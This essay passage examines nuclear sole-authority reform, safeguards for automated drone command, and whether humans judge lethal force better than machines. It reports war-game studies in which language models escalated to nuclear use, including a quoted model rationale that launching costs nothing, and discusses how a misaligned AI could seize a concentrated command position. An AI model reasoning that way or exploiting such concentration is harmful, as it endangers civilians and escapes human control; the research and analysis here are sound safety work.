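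The case for sole authority is that it keeps nuclear weapons under civilian control and lets the United States respond within minutes. War on the Rocks reports that almost all other nuclear-armed states claim some version of the two-person rule, and that many give an important role to a defense minister or the head of the general staff. China seems closer to the American arrangement, since the chairman of its Central Military Commission alone can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Sole authority can also make retaliation harder. The Institute for Law & AI observes that assassinating the president might leave the United States less able to use its arsenal until it was clear who had taken over.

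The war with Iran revived the issue in 2026. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president showed psychological traits that could lead to an indefensible nuclear strike. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, that by November more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear strike.

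Congress has considered limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons before. In 1972, Senator William Fulbright tried to forbid nuclear use without a declaration of war. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have sponsored a narrower bill, which would let the president retaliate but forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorized nuclear weapons. After a Senate hearing in November 2017, the committee's Republican chairman said he did "not see a legislative solution today", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The bill has since been reintroduced, with no Republican cosponsors in either chamber, according to Resistbot's *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition in its favor.

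Days after that hearing, Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed adding people to the launch chain instead. They worried mostly about a president who starts a nuclear war "without good cause". For any first use of nuclear weapons, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal.

Gronlund and colleagues object that a president could fire cabinet members who refused, and then fire their replacements until someone agreed. They would rather require consent from the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House, whom the president cannot dismiss. The government already tracks their locations in case one has to take over. Jonas and McWhorter (2021) argue in *Nuclear Launch Authority* that a Speaker from the other party would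 invite political bargaining, and that giving Congress a vote on a particular weapon would violate the separation of powers. They would instead require consent from the vice president and the defense secretary, who would have to consult military lawyers and share their advice.

| Proposal | Who must agree | What they must judge | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill | Congress | Whether to declare war and allow nuclear use in it | First use |
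| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general | Whether the order is genuine and legal | First use |
| Gronlund and colleagues | Next two in the line of succession | Whether the president is fit to give the order, and whether it is lawful | Any use, if there is time to reach them |
| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defense secretary | Whether to consent, after legal advice | First use |

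Certifying that an order is genuine adds another test of authority. It could usefully stop a hacker who imitates the president, but any order Nixon gave would have passed. If a vote were required, Congress would consider whether the country has a good reason to fight. But once Congress approved, the president would decide alone whether and when to launch, perhaps years later and in a war that had changed completely.

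The legal certification comes closest to a check on whether a launch is justified. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair explained that the attorney general would have to find the attack proportional, not indiscriminate, and necessary because no alternative would be enough. Answered honestly, those questions would cover much of what makes a launch justified. The test could still become a formality. Military lawyers have already approved the existing war plans, and Blair doubts that they were strict, since many hundreds of the aim points are inside cities. But according to Inkstick's *Presidents do have limits on nuclear use but need more*, the prepared options are legal only in specified circumstances. Someone would have to establish that those circumstances existed, and Gronlund and colleagues doubt that anyone in the Pentagon command center currently has that job.

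Most of the proposals cover only first use, so they would not obviously stop a launch prompted by a false alarm, which is the case that has come closest to happening. A president who believes the alarm thinks the country is already under attack. The proposal from Gronlund and colleagues would cover this case because it also applies to retaliation and launch on warning. However, it lets the president decide alone if nobody else can be reached in time, so the check might be missing in a surprise attack, real or imagined, where it would matter most.

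In the earlier example of 1,000 contemplated launches, of which 100 are justified, the result depends on whether the extra officials judge the order or only confirm that it is genuine. All 1,000 orders come from the president, so officials who only confirm this would pass every one. If a vice president would approve 95 percent of the justified launches and 40 percent of the unjustified ones, 95 justified and 360 unjustified launches would remain. A second official with the same approval rates, judging independently, would reduce these to about 90 and 144, but one who always copied the vice president would leave them unchanged. A Speaker who hates the president and refuses everything would protect better against a mad president, but would also block the 100 justified launches, making the check useless for deterrence.

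In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, Whitlark (2019) argues against new limits. She accepts that current checks verify procedure and that few establish whether a launch is justified, but argues that requiring more approvals would take time, risk leaks and make adversaries doubt that the United States would act, which might tempt them to attack. A divided Congress might never authorize nuclear use, however good the reason. She would instead have the defense secretary and attorney general consult Congress in peacetime. She would also educate presidents better, since even Kennedy, who knew a great deal about the subject, was shocked to learn that one Soviet missile landing near an American city could cause 600,000 casualties.

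Her argument is strong against requiring a vote of 535 legislators, but much weaker against requiring two signatures for a first strike. A president considering a first strike usually has hours or days, and consulting two people takes minutes. The requirement is harder to defend when an enemy seems about to launch. Allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first might also worry, though it is hard to see why they should want that threat to depend on one person's mood. Jonas and McWhorter object that a president would probably consult advisers anyway, and could ignore them.

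The generals' assurance that officers would refuse an illegal order has weaknesses besides timing. Blair notes that it would not cover an order that was legal but horribly unwise, and that the generals never explained what an illegal order would look like. He also sees a conflict with civilian control, because officers who refuse often enough to restrain a president have taken some of the president's power.

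### What obedient machines take away

Refusal is an imperfect safeguard, and it is possible only because people carry out orders. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organization Forethought, Torges (2026) considers what happens when machines replace those people.

An army turns general orders into specific ones. An order to take an island becomes orders to steer a ship, prepare landing craft and attack certain targets. The system depends on obedience, but people at each level keep a little independence and may stop a bad order. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful".

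Drones that always obey remove the protection provided by people who might hesitate to carry out an order. The US Air Force is developing drones that replace human wingmen, flying beside a crewed plane and taking directions from it. In the next stage, a lead drone receives an order, such as to suppress the air defenses in a sector, and divides the work among the others by itself. The same change could in principle happen at higher levels of command, until one person directs an entire automated force. A hacker, an officer planning a coup, or an AI system with goals its makers did not intend would then need to take over only that position. The danger rises well before this extreme, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

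Torges writes that in today's militaries no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe. That is too generous, since a president's nuclear order might. But he knows that nuclear command has long had the same concentration of power, and he takes his remedies from it:

- Integrity of command ensures that weapons act only on genuine orders. It relies on codes and on well-protected communications.
- Containment limits how much of the force one compromised person or system can reach, and avoids giving every weapon the same weakness.
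- Soundness of command checks the orders themselves, by requiring a second party to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

Commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from outsiders. They often resist soundness because it constrains them, and usually nobody can introduce it without their agreement. The reform proposals fit this pattern, since no president has given up sole authority. Coded locks fit it less neatly. They are the clearest example of integrity, but generals resisted them because they protected the president's control while reducing the generals' own.

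Some of the danger is speculative. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks it unlikely that rogue AI will use military force to overthrow governments. But he considers poorly controlled military AI a serious threat already, and thinks many remedies for it would also reduce the more extreme risks. Even an army that doubts AI will ever attempt a coup has reason to protect its drone network from foreign intelligence services.

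### A swarm under one commander

In 2024, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. Software chose the targets. The manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," meaning everything in the selected area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people.

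With a swarm a hundred times larger, one commander might order 1,000 drones to destroy armored vehicles inside a marked area between 2 and 4 p.m.

Each order carries a digital signature, and the drones reject any order without one. The order also specifies the area and the hours, so nobody can reuse it the next day. Sensors like the flight sensors in nuclear weapons keep each warhead from arming until the drone has flown some distance and reached the area. These measures stop forged orders and many accidents on the ground. But if the commander's staff marks the wrong village on the map, every drone will still confirm the signature and fly there.

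Containment divides the swarm into ten groups of 100, each with its own keys, its own controller and preferably its own software. If the enemy has a 2 percent chance of obtaining any one set of keys during a campaign, a single set for the whole swarm creates a 2 percent chance of losing control of all 1,000 drones. With ten independent sets, the chance of losing at least one group rises to 18 percent, but the chance of losing half the swarm or more falls below one in a million. On average the army loses control of 20 drones in both cases. Containment therefore replaces a rare disaster with more frequent small failures, which is worthwhile if a small failure is tolerable. Most of the benefit disappears if all ten controllers run the same flawed program, because the groups would no longer fail independently.

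To check that the order is sound, a second officer with access to different intelligence has to agree before anyone releases the swarm. The 1,000 drones are also split into ten groups, each under an officer who can refuse a clearly unlawful order. If each officer independently refuses such an order one time in five, the chance that all ten comply is about 11 percent, and on average two groups stay on the ground. If the same officers also refuse 2 percent of lawful orders by mistake, an average lawful attack goes ahead with 980 drones. Real officers would do worse, because they fear punishment and tend to do what their colleagues do. But even one refusal delays part of the attack and shows others that something is wrong. If one commander controlled all the drones directly, there would be no group officers to refuse.

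An army could instead program the drones to refuse certain attacks, such as those on listed hospitals. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that such systems are controlled mainly through their design, and that real-time supervision cannot reliably make up for a bad one. Software can apply a rule to every drone without fear or fatigue. But whoever can update the software can delete the rule, so it binds a commander only if someone else has to approve the update. An enemy might also learn to trigger refusals, and could then stop the whole swarm at once.

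Most commanders would accept signed orders and separate groups without much argument, but they would probably resist the second officer and the refusals. Some of this resistance appeared in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when Defense Secretary Hegseth ruled out any supplier's "veto power" over operations. A government can sensibly reject a private company's veto and still accept one from a second officer, who belongs to the chain of command and answers to military law.

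### From a few weapons to very many

Nuclear weapons are kept in silos, submarines and guarded storage, but drones regularly crash, get lost or are captured, so an army has to assume that the enemy can take one apart. Any secret stored in a drone must therefore be useless for controlling the others. Signing orders takes few resources per drone. Distributing and replacing keys is harder, because units receive new drones every week and lose them just as fast.

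Requiring a second signature on every drone flight would take a lot of staff. If an army launches 5,000 drones a day and two officers spend one minute each on every flight, the work takes 167 hours a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. An officer can establish little in a minute, though, and at 20 minutes each the army would need more than 400 people. If two officers instead spent 20 minutes each on approving the release of 100 drones at a time, four or five people would be enough. The nuclear practice of adding signatures therefore suits the release of a large group much better than the choice of each target.

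Jamming limits which checks are possible after a weapon is released. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the fragility of AI models is most dangerous where communications fail and there is no human fail-safe. A drone that has lost its link can still check its location and the time, but it cannot receive a new order from the commander. Neither can a nuclear missile after launch, but a drone can be programmed to return or disarm when its permission expires.

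Limiting an accident to one weapon works better for drones than for nuclear weapons. A single warhead would still destroy a city, whereas an accident with one drone would be a tragedy of a kind that already happens in war. But the drones have to stay separate enough that they don't fail together, and armies have strong commercial and practical reasons to buy thousands of identical drones with identical software, which could all share the same fault.

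Frequent use makes safeguards easier to check, because an army that attacks every day can compare what its officers approved with what its weapons hit. Without records of both, it cannot know whether requiring a second signature stops anything. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants armed forces to document every use of AI in operations and publish audits of decisions that kill civilians, partly so that investigators can find a failure before it "repeats at scale".

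Drone software also changes much faster than a warhead's lock, so a safeguard that works now may stop working within months. Nuclear safeguards need new inspections too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called in September 2026 for every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards as AI enters nuclear weapons systems.

Installing coded locks took the United States decades, even with presidents in favor. Kennedy gave his order in 1962, some smaller weapons still had no locks in 1974, and the Navy finished only in the mid-1990s. A check that commanders dislike will presumably take longer unless they have an incentive to accept it. Blair suggested that Congress withhold money for new nuclear weapons until the executive branch added people to the launch procedure. Whitlark, who opposes that change, would also tie new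 funding to more consultation. For drones, Congress could similarly make its approval of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command conditional on a second officer's consent to any large release, although the Pentagon has already prepared a way to start the command without new legislation.

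## What a person can judge that a machine cannot

People who want a human decision on every attack believe that a person can, at least sometimes, tell whether an attack is justified, and that neither a lock nor a machine can. They say machines lack an understanding of context and intentions, legal judgment about civilian deaths, compassion, fear of death, guilt, and the ability to answer for a killing afterward. Some of these would help an officer tell a justified attack from an unjustified one, and others may be worth keeping even if they don't make decisions more accurate.

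### Context, intent and proportion

Heyns (2013), the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made an early case for human judgment in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He pointed out that a weapon might have to determine whether a soldier is surrendering, or whether someone carrying a large piece of metal is a fighter in plain clothes or a civilian. A sensor can detect the metal, but telling a fighter from a civilian depends on what the person intends to do with it.

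Reading intentions clearly bears on whether a decision to shoot is right, because no one may shoot a soldier who is surrendering. Heyns did not assume that people always read intentions better than machines. He noted that a frightened soldier may shoot a stranger on instinct, while a robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. He concluded that autonomous weapons might meet the legal standard in some settings, such as returning fire on a traditional battlefield, and fail it in others.

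Some of his technical pessimism is out of date. In 2013 software could hardly describe an ordinary photograph, while today's models can describe what the people in it are probably doing. But this progress is weak evidence of how often a cheap drone would misread a surrender through smoke.

Under the laws of war, whether expected civilian harm is excessive depends on the military advantage the attacker expects. Software may well be better than an officer at predicting how many civilians a bomb will kill, but deciding whether destroying a radar is worth four civilian lives is a value judgment. The answer can change overnight, because the radar may matter a great deal before an air raid and hardly at all after it. Lawyers usually ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided.

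*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that rules like this one already contain an implicit requirement for human judgment. If that is right, using a machine that always agreed with the best commanders would still break the law, because no person had weighed the deaths. This argument is about who may decide, so a machine's accuracy can't rebut it. But the commander standard could also be read as describing how good a decision has to be, and then a good enough machine could meet it. The people who developed the standard had only human commanders to think about, so its wording doesn't favor either reading.

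### A Ranger platoon in Khowst

In August 2009 an American Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. The platoon leader authorized them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

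Ramos (2026), who gave the order, tells the story in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He accepts that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he does not conclude that a machine should have decided. On a ruined street, he argues, a crouching child could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and working out which requires judgment that more data and computing power won't supply.

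His own case does not support this well. He had elite soldiers, air support and several sources that agreed, and he still got it wrong. Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes, and tired men who have heard that the enemy is near are all likely to see enemies. A fairly simple device might also have caught the error, since a tracker showing where every Ranger was could have blocked the shots without any understanding of war.

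Neither the wrong decision in Khowst nor Petrov's correct one shows how well people judge in general. There, having a person in charge made a clear difference only after the order. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, and he was still thinking about it seventeen years later. That may matter a great deal to the wounded men, but it didn't make the order more accurate.

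### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin used human feelings as an argument in favor of machines. Soldiers commit many of their worst acts out of fear, anger or revenge, and a machine that has none of these might obey the laws of war better than they do. Heyns reports that Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep their attacks within the law. Heyns wanted governments to halt work on such weapons, but he accepted much of Arkin's argument. He wrote that robots would not act out of panic or spite, and that they do not rape. He also reported the view that the fair comparison is with how soldiers actually behave, "which is not always a very high standard".

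Arkin replies that if fear makes a soldier at a checkpoint fire at harmless drivers, removing the fear should prevent wrongful killings without preventing many justified ones. That is plausible for the checkpoint. But a machine without fear will also carry out a massacre if its commander orders one and disables the governor. *Crimes of dispassion*, a reply to claims that autonomous weapons would be more humane, adds that authorization and routine can weaken the moral restraint of the people who use these weapons.

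Compassion can make a soldier spare someone he could lawfully kill, such as a sleeping conscript. Heyns valued this, arguing that soldiers sometimes do better than the legal minimum and that a machine that only meets the minimum never will. Sparing the conscript is a wrongful block if "justified" means lawful, but if it means morally right, compassion may correct an error in the law. Compassion can also improve a soldier's information, since someone who pities a stranger may look at him more closely. But people tend to feel most compassion for those who resemble them.

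Heyns also wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore have no power of life and death over people. Mortality matters most before a war begins. Leaders and voters who fear losing their own people are slower to fight, so robots that spare them that loss could make wars easier to start. This fear discourages just and unjust wars alike, much as Fisher's knife would discourage any nuclear launch, but it also gives people a reason to ask whether a war is necessary.

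The same fear of death can make a soldier on the battlefield shoot sooner, and a drone pilot on another continent is in no danger. If a human were required because he fears being killed, remotely piloted drones would not meet the requirement, even though a person controls them.

People feel guilt after a decision, but they can anticipate it while deciding. An officer who dreads the guilt of killing a family may check the house again. Anticipating guilt improves decisions only if the officer expects to feel worse about a wrongful strike than about a lawful one.

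### Language models in crisis games

Arkin had to argue in the abstract about what a machine without fear would do, but researchers can now put language models into simulated crises and measure how they behave.

The first experiments used models that are now obsolete. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated fourteen days of dealings among eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, with no human players. It tested five models from three starting points, ten times each, and all five models escalated. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 percent of its actions, once giving as its reason, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

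*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and the researchers ran 80 games with the models for each setup. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI-enabled weapon help with targeting. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, which suggests that the models were poor at imitating particular people.

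Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a longer and much more dangerous game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of moves that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a random accident built into the game escalated a less extreme move by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly.

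The rules explain part of this, because whichever side made the more escalatory move gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. When it faced defeat by a fixed date, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of them. No generals played under the same rules, so nobody knows what they would have done.

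Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the game to one move. A model advises a nuclear-armed country competing for a resource with a country that has no nuclear weapons. Launching always wins, nobody can retaliate, and the model is told to win, with no mention of morality. Touchent tested nine models, 30 times in each condition. Even when their side was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in every English-language run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

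Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 percent to zero when the same question about the same war was put in Japanese. In the English runs, Sonnet launched 8 percent of the time when its written reasoning contained moral words and 65 percent of the time when it didn't. Touchent cannot tell whether the moral words caused the restraint. But the result gives less reason to hope that a machine without fear would behave well. In one run where Sonnet launched, its written reasoning included the calm statement that "the marginal cost of launching is zero".

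A rough version of the odds formula also applies to the scenarios. In the English runs, Opus launched 90 percent of the time when its side would otherwise lose and never when it was already winning, so its choices at least depended on whether it needed to launch. GPT-5.2 launched every time in both cases. But even when Opus needed the strike to win, it was destroying a defenseless country over a resource, which is unjustified by any reasonable standard.

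*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far more restraint. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios written by experts, with real countries in the leading role. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, but the models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. When they were asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time.

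GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 tests.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons or recommended their use |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent, in English, already winning | Every run |
| Jensen and colleagues, crisis scenarios | Under 2% of answers |

A game has many turns, so the percentage of games with an escalation will be higher than the percentage of answers with one. That can't explain the difference between the last two rows, because the model makes a single decision in both tests. The same model went from always escalating to almost never escalating when the situation, the instructions and the options changed. A model's escalation rate means little without a description of what the researchers told it to do.

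### What the games can show

A game can show that a model can make a particular mistake, and that its advice changes with a deadline or language that should be irrelevant. Anyone who wants software to help prepare a president's options needs to know this. But a game can't show how often the mistake would happen in a real crisis, where no rules award territory for escalating. When Touchent asked models directly about a nuclear strike, several refused to answer, so Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic game.

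A game without people cannot show that people would do better than models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with teams of students at American universities in four exercises, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second, which is about the rate expected from guessing among three to six options. Students and models both tended to choose harsher actions in the second round. The comparison shows that the models were poor stand-ins for the students, but it does not show whether the students or the models chose better.

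Ordinary people aren't reliably restrained either. In the survey about a war with Iran, about three in ten Americans chose a nuclear strike on a city. No model in the benchmark recommended a nuclear strike nearly that often. The questions were different, but it would be unfair to compare the models' worst results with a president who never makes mistakes.

Developers have since released more capable models, which will probably read a situation more accurately but won't necessarily show more restraint. Claude won the most games in Payne's tournament partly by doing what it had announced while the stakes were low, then going further than that once they were high. Results for one version don't carry over to the next, so an army would have to repeat its tests after every update.

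All these games test strategy, whereas a drone above a street has to identify who is a fighter. The games are therefore better evidence about the advice a president might receive than about autonomous weapons. They also weaken the case for letting a language model decide on a nuclear launch, though no nuclear power proposes this.

### Who answers for the dead

Part of the case for requiring a human decision would hold even if machines judged better than people. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He could find no such person when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. The designers built the weapon to act independently, the officer who sent it did not choose the target and may have been unable to predict it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow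 concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a sufficiently senior person, such as a general, could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. They call this a "blank check". The general would have agreed to the risk and would have a strong reason to test the weapon first, though it may still seem unfair to blame them for an error nobody could have foreseen. Heyns raised a similar idea, along with a requirement that weapons record what they do so that investigators can review every killing.

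The objection to Fisher's knife is that it doesn't distinguish right launches from wrong ones. This doesn't refute Sparrow, because he doesn't claim that people make fewer mistakes than machines. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in a campaign and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill 5. Sparrow can still object that nobody is responsible for those 5 deaths. But he has to explain why having someone to blame is worth 15 more deaths, when the 15 people who would die might reasonably disagree.

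### Dignity

Heyns made a similar argument about dignity. He wrote that even if autonomous weapons obeyed the law and saved lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, in which case nothing could justify using them. This principle would protect enemy soldiers as well as civilians. He thought a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. He likened leaving it to a machine to using a mechanized pesticide, and argued that doing so removes a chance to deliberate.

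Asaro holds much the same view. He writes that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life," which Kahn (2022) quotes as an admirably clear statement of the case for a ban. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms would reduce people to "data points".

But killing people with ordinary weapons doesn't show them much respect either. An artillery crew that shells a map square may know nothing about the people in it. Sparrow concedes part of this in a later paper, *Robots and respect*. He writes that the strongest form of the dignity argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely a tool its commanders use to kill, what counts as disrespect is largely a matter of convention. He still thinks this is enough to support a ban. A 2016 response, also called *Robots and Respect*, argues that the difference between autonomous and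 accepted weapons is an illusion.

Sparrow's fallback appeal to convention has some merit. How to treat a corpse is also largely a matter of convention, and most people think desecrating one is seriously wrong even though the dead feel nothing. A society could treat leaving a killing to a machine as wrong in the same way, but it would still have to decide how many additional deaths it would accept to keep that convention.

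Another argument is that a machine can't act for the right reasons, and that nobody can write moral reasoning as code. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes this view and rejects it. Language models have weakened the point about code, since they learn from examples instead of following moral rules written by a programmer. The point about reasons would also count against a soldier who kills a lawful target out of hatred, which the laws of war don't forbid.

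The nuclear rule gives these arguments little support. A president who orders a launch can't consider each of millions of victims, and a human decision doesn't make their deaths more dignified. If dignity requires someone to weigh every life, a large nuclear strike is among the worst possible violations, even though a person ordered it. The rule fits Sparrow's argument somewhat better, because it makes one identifiable person responsible. But there might be nobody left to hold that person accountable, and fear of a catastrophic mistake explains the rule well enough without any theory of blame.

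For an ordinary strike, respecting human dignity takes more than a rule that a person must approve it. If dignity requires someone to think about the life at stake, an officer who approves a target after a glance at the screen has not done so, and the officer's involvement does nothing for the person killed.

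## Whether the person in the loop judges or only approves

An officer who glances at a screen and approves the target satisfies a rule that a person must approve every attack. The nuclear analogy assumes that the person will do more than that. Whether people do is mostly an empirical question, with evidence from simulations, experiments and recent wars.

### Fifteen minutes and three options

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card with the president's codes, is meant to approximate the decision a president would face during a missile attack. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, published transcripts of participants' sessions and of the interviews afterward. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, who works at a peace research institute in Hamburg, collected the data from September to December 2021, according to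 Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with them.

In a virtual-reality simulation, each participant plays the president. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes how an alarm blares and a voice announces a national emergency and asks the president to follow a military officer. Warning systems report nuclear missiles on course for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the president has 15 minutes to respond, and the available retaliatory strikes would kill between 5 and 45 million people. The simulation ends when an aide displays the codes for ordering a launch.

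Kütt told the Guardian that the great majority of participants chose one of the three options offered and very few decided not to respond. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* reproduces the interview.

Retaliating isn't necessarily a mistake, and some participants may have decided after careful thought that it was right. But other research suggests that the options people are shown strongly influence what they choose. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, from The Arithmetic of Compassion, reports that many people choose "no launch" when researchers list it as an option. When researchers leave it out, most people choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. Scientific American reports that answers in the survey about a nuclear strike on Iran also changed a lot with how the researchers presented the options. If adding an option can change the decision,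 the planner who writes the list is partly making that decision.

Time pressure presumably has the same effect, because choosing from a list is quicker than thinking of something that isn't on it. Weiner told the Guardian that people felt they were deciding under uncertainty. In *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, she lists shortcuts that people take in a crisis, such as holding on to an irrelevant earlier suggestion. She is particularly concerned that people take very risky gambles to avoid a loss, and a president with missiles on the way would probably see the choice as a way to avoid one.

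The study consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security concluded, in its announcement of a seminar on the study, that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide during an attack. That seems fair, though the participants knew that nobody would die, and we can't tell from their overall preference for retaliation how much of it came from time pressure and how much from the options they were given.

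### Experiments on automation bias

Participants in the simulation had to choose a response, whereas an officer who reviews a target already has an answer suggested by software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors it does not flag.

Relying on a machine can make a person perform worse than having no machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually told them when something needed attention but failed to announce a few events. Students without the computer caught 97 percent of those events, compared with 59 percent for students who had it.

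In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered first, then saw a recommendation from a human or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. A short course on new software might therefore give a military reviewer just enough training to become overconfident in it. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

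These participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so soldiers might do better. Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise helps but doesn't solve the problem. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

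Other medical studies have found much smaller effects. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. The size of the bias depends on the task and the design of the system, so an army can't assume that a figure from a hospital applies to a targeting cell.

Experiments about nuclear warning are rarer. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a survey that put participants in a position like Petrov's, but with an AI system advising them. The thesis found evidence of automation bias in both people and language models. If that result holds up, having a second AI check the first may not remove the bias.

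People can still add a great deal when they examine the images themselves. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the version of the Pentagon's Maven software they were using. The software has changed since then, but the gap suggests that a reviewer who studied the image and not just the software's label could have caught many of that version's mistakes.

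### A minute at a Patriot battery

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a track with that label, apparently heading for them, and received no signal identifying it as friendly.

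According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system. Their battery had no link to the wider air-defense network because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was about to change.

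Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, operators responded to a false missile track by ordering launchers to be made ready, which was enough for the system to fire because it was in automatic mode. If that account is right, a person took the last step without meaning to attack anything, so the launch hardly counts as a human decision even by the loosest standard.

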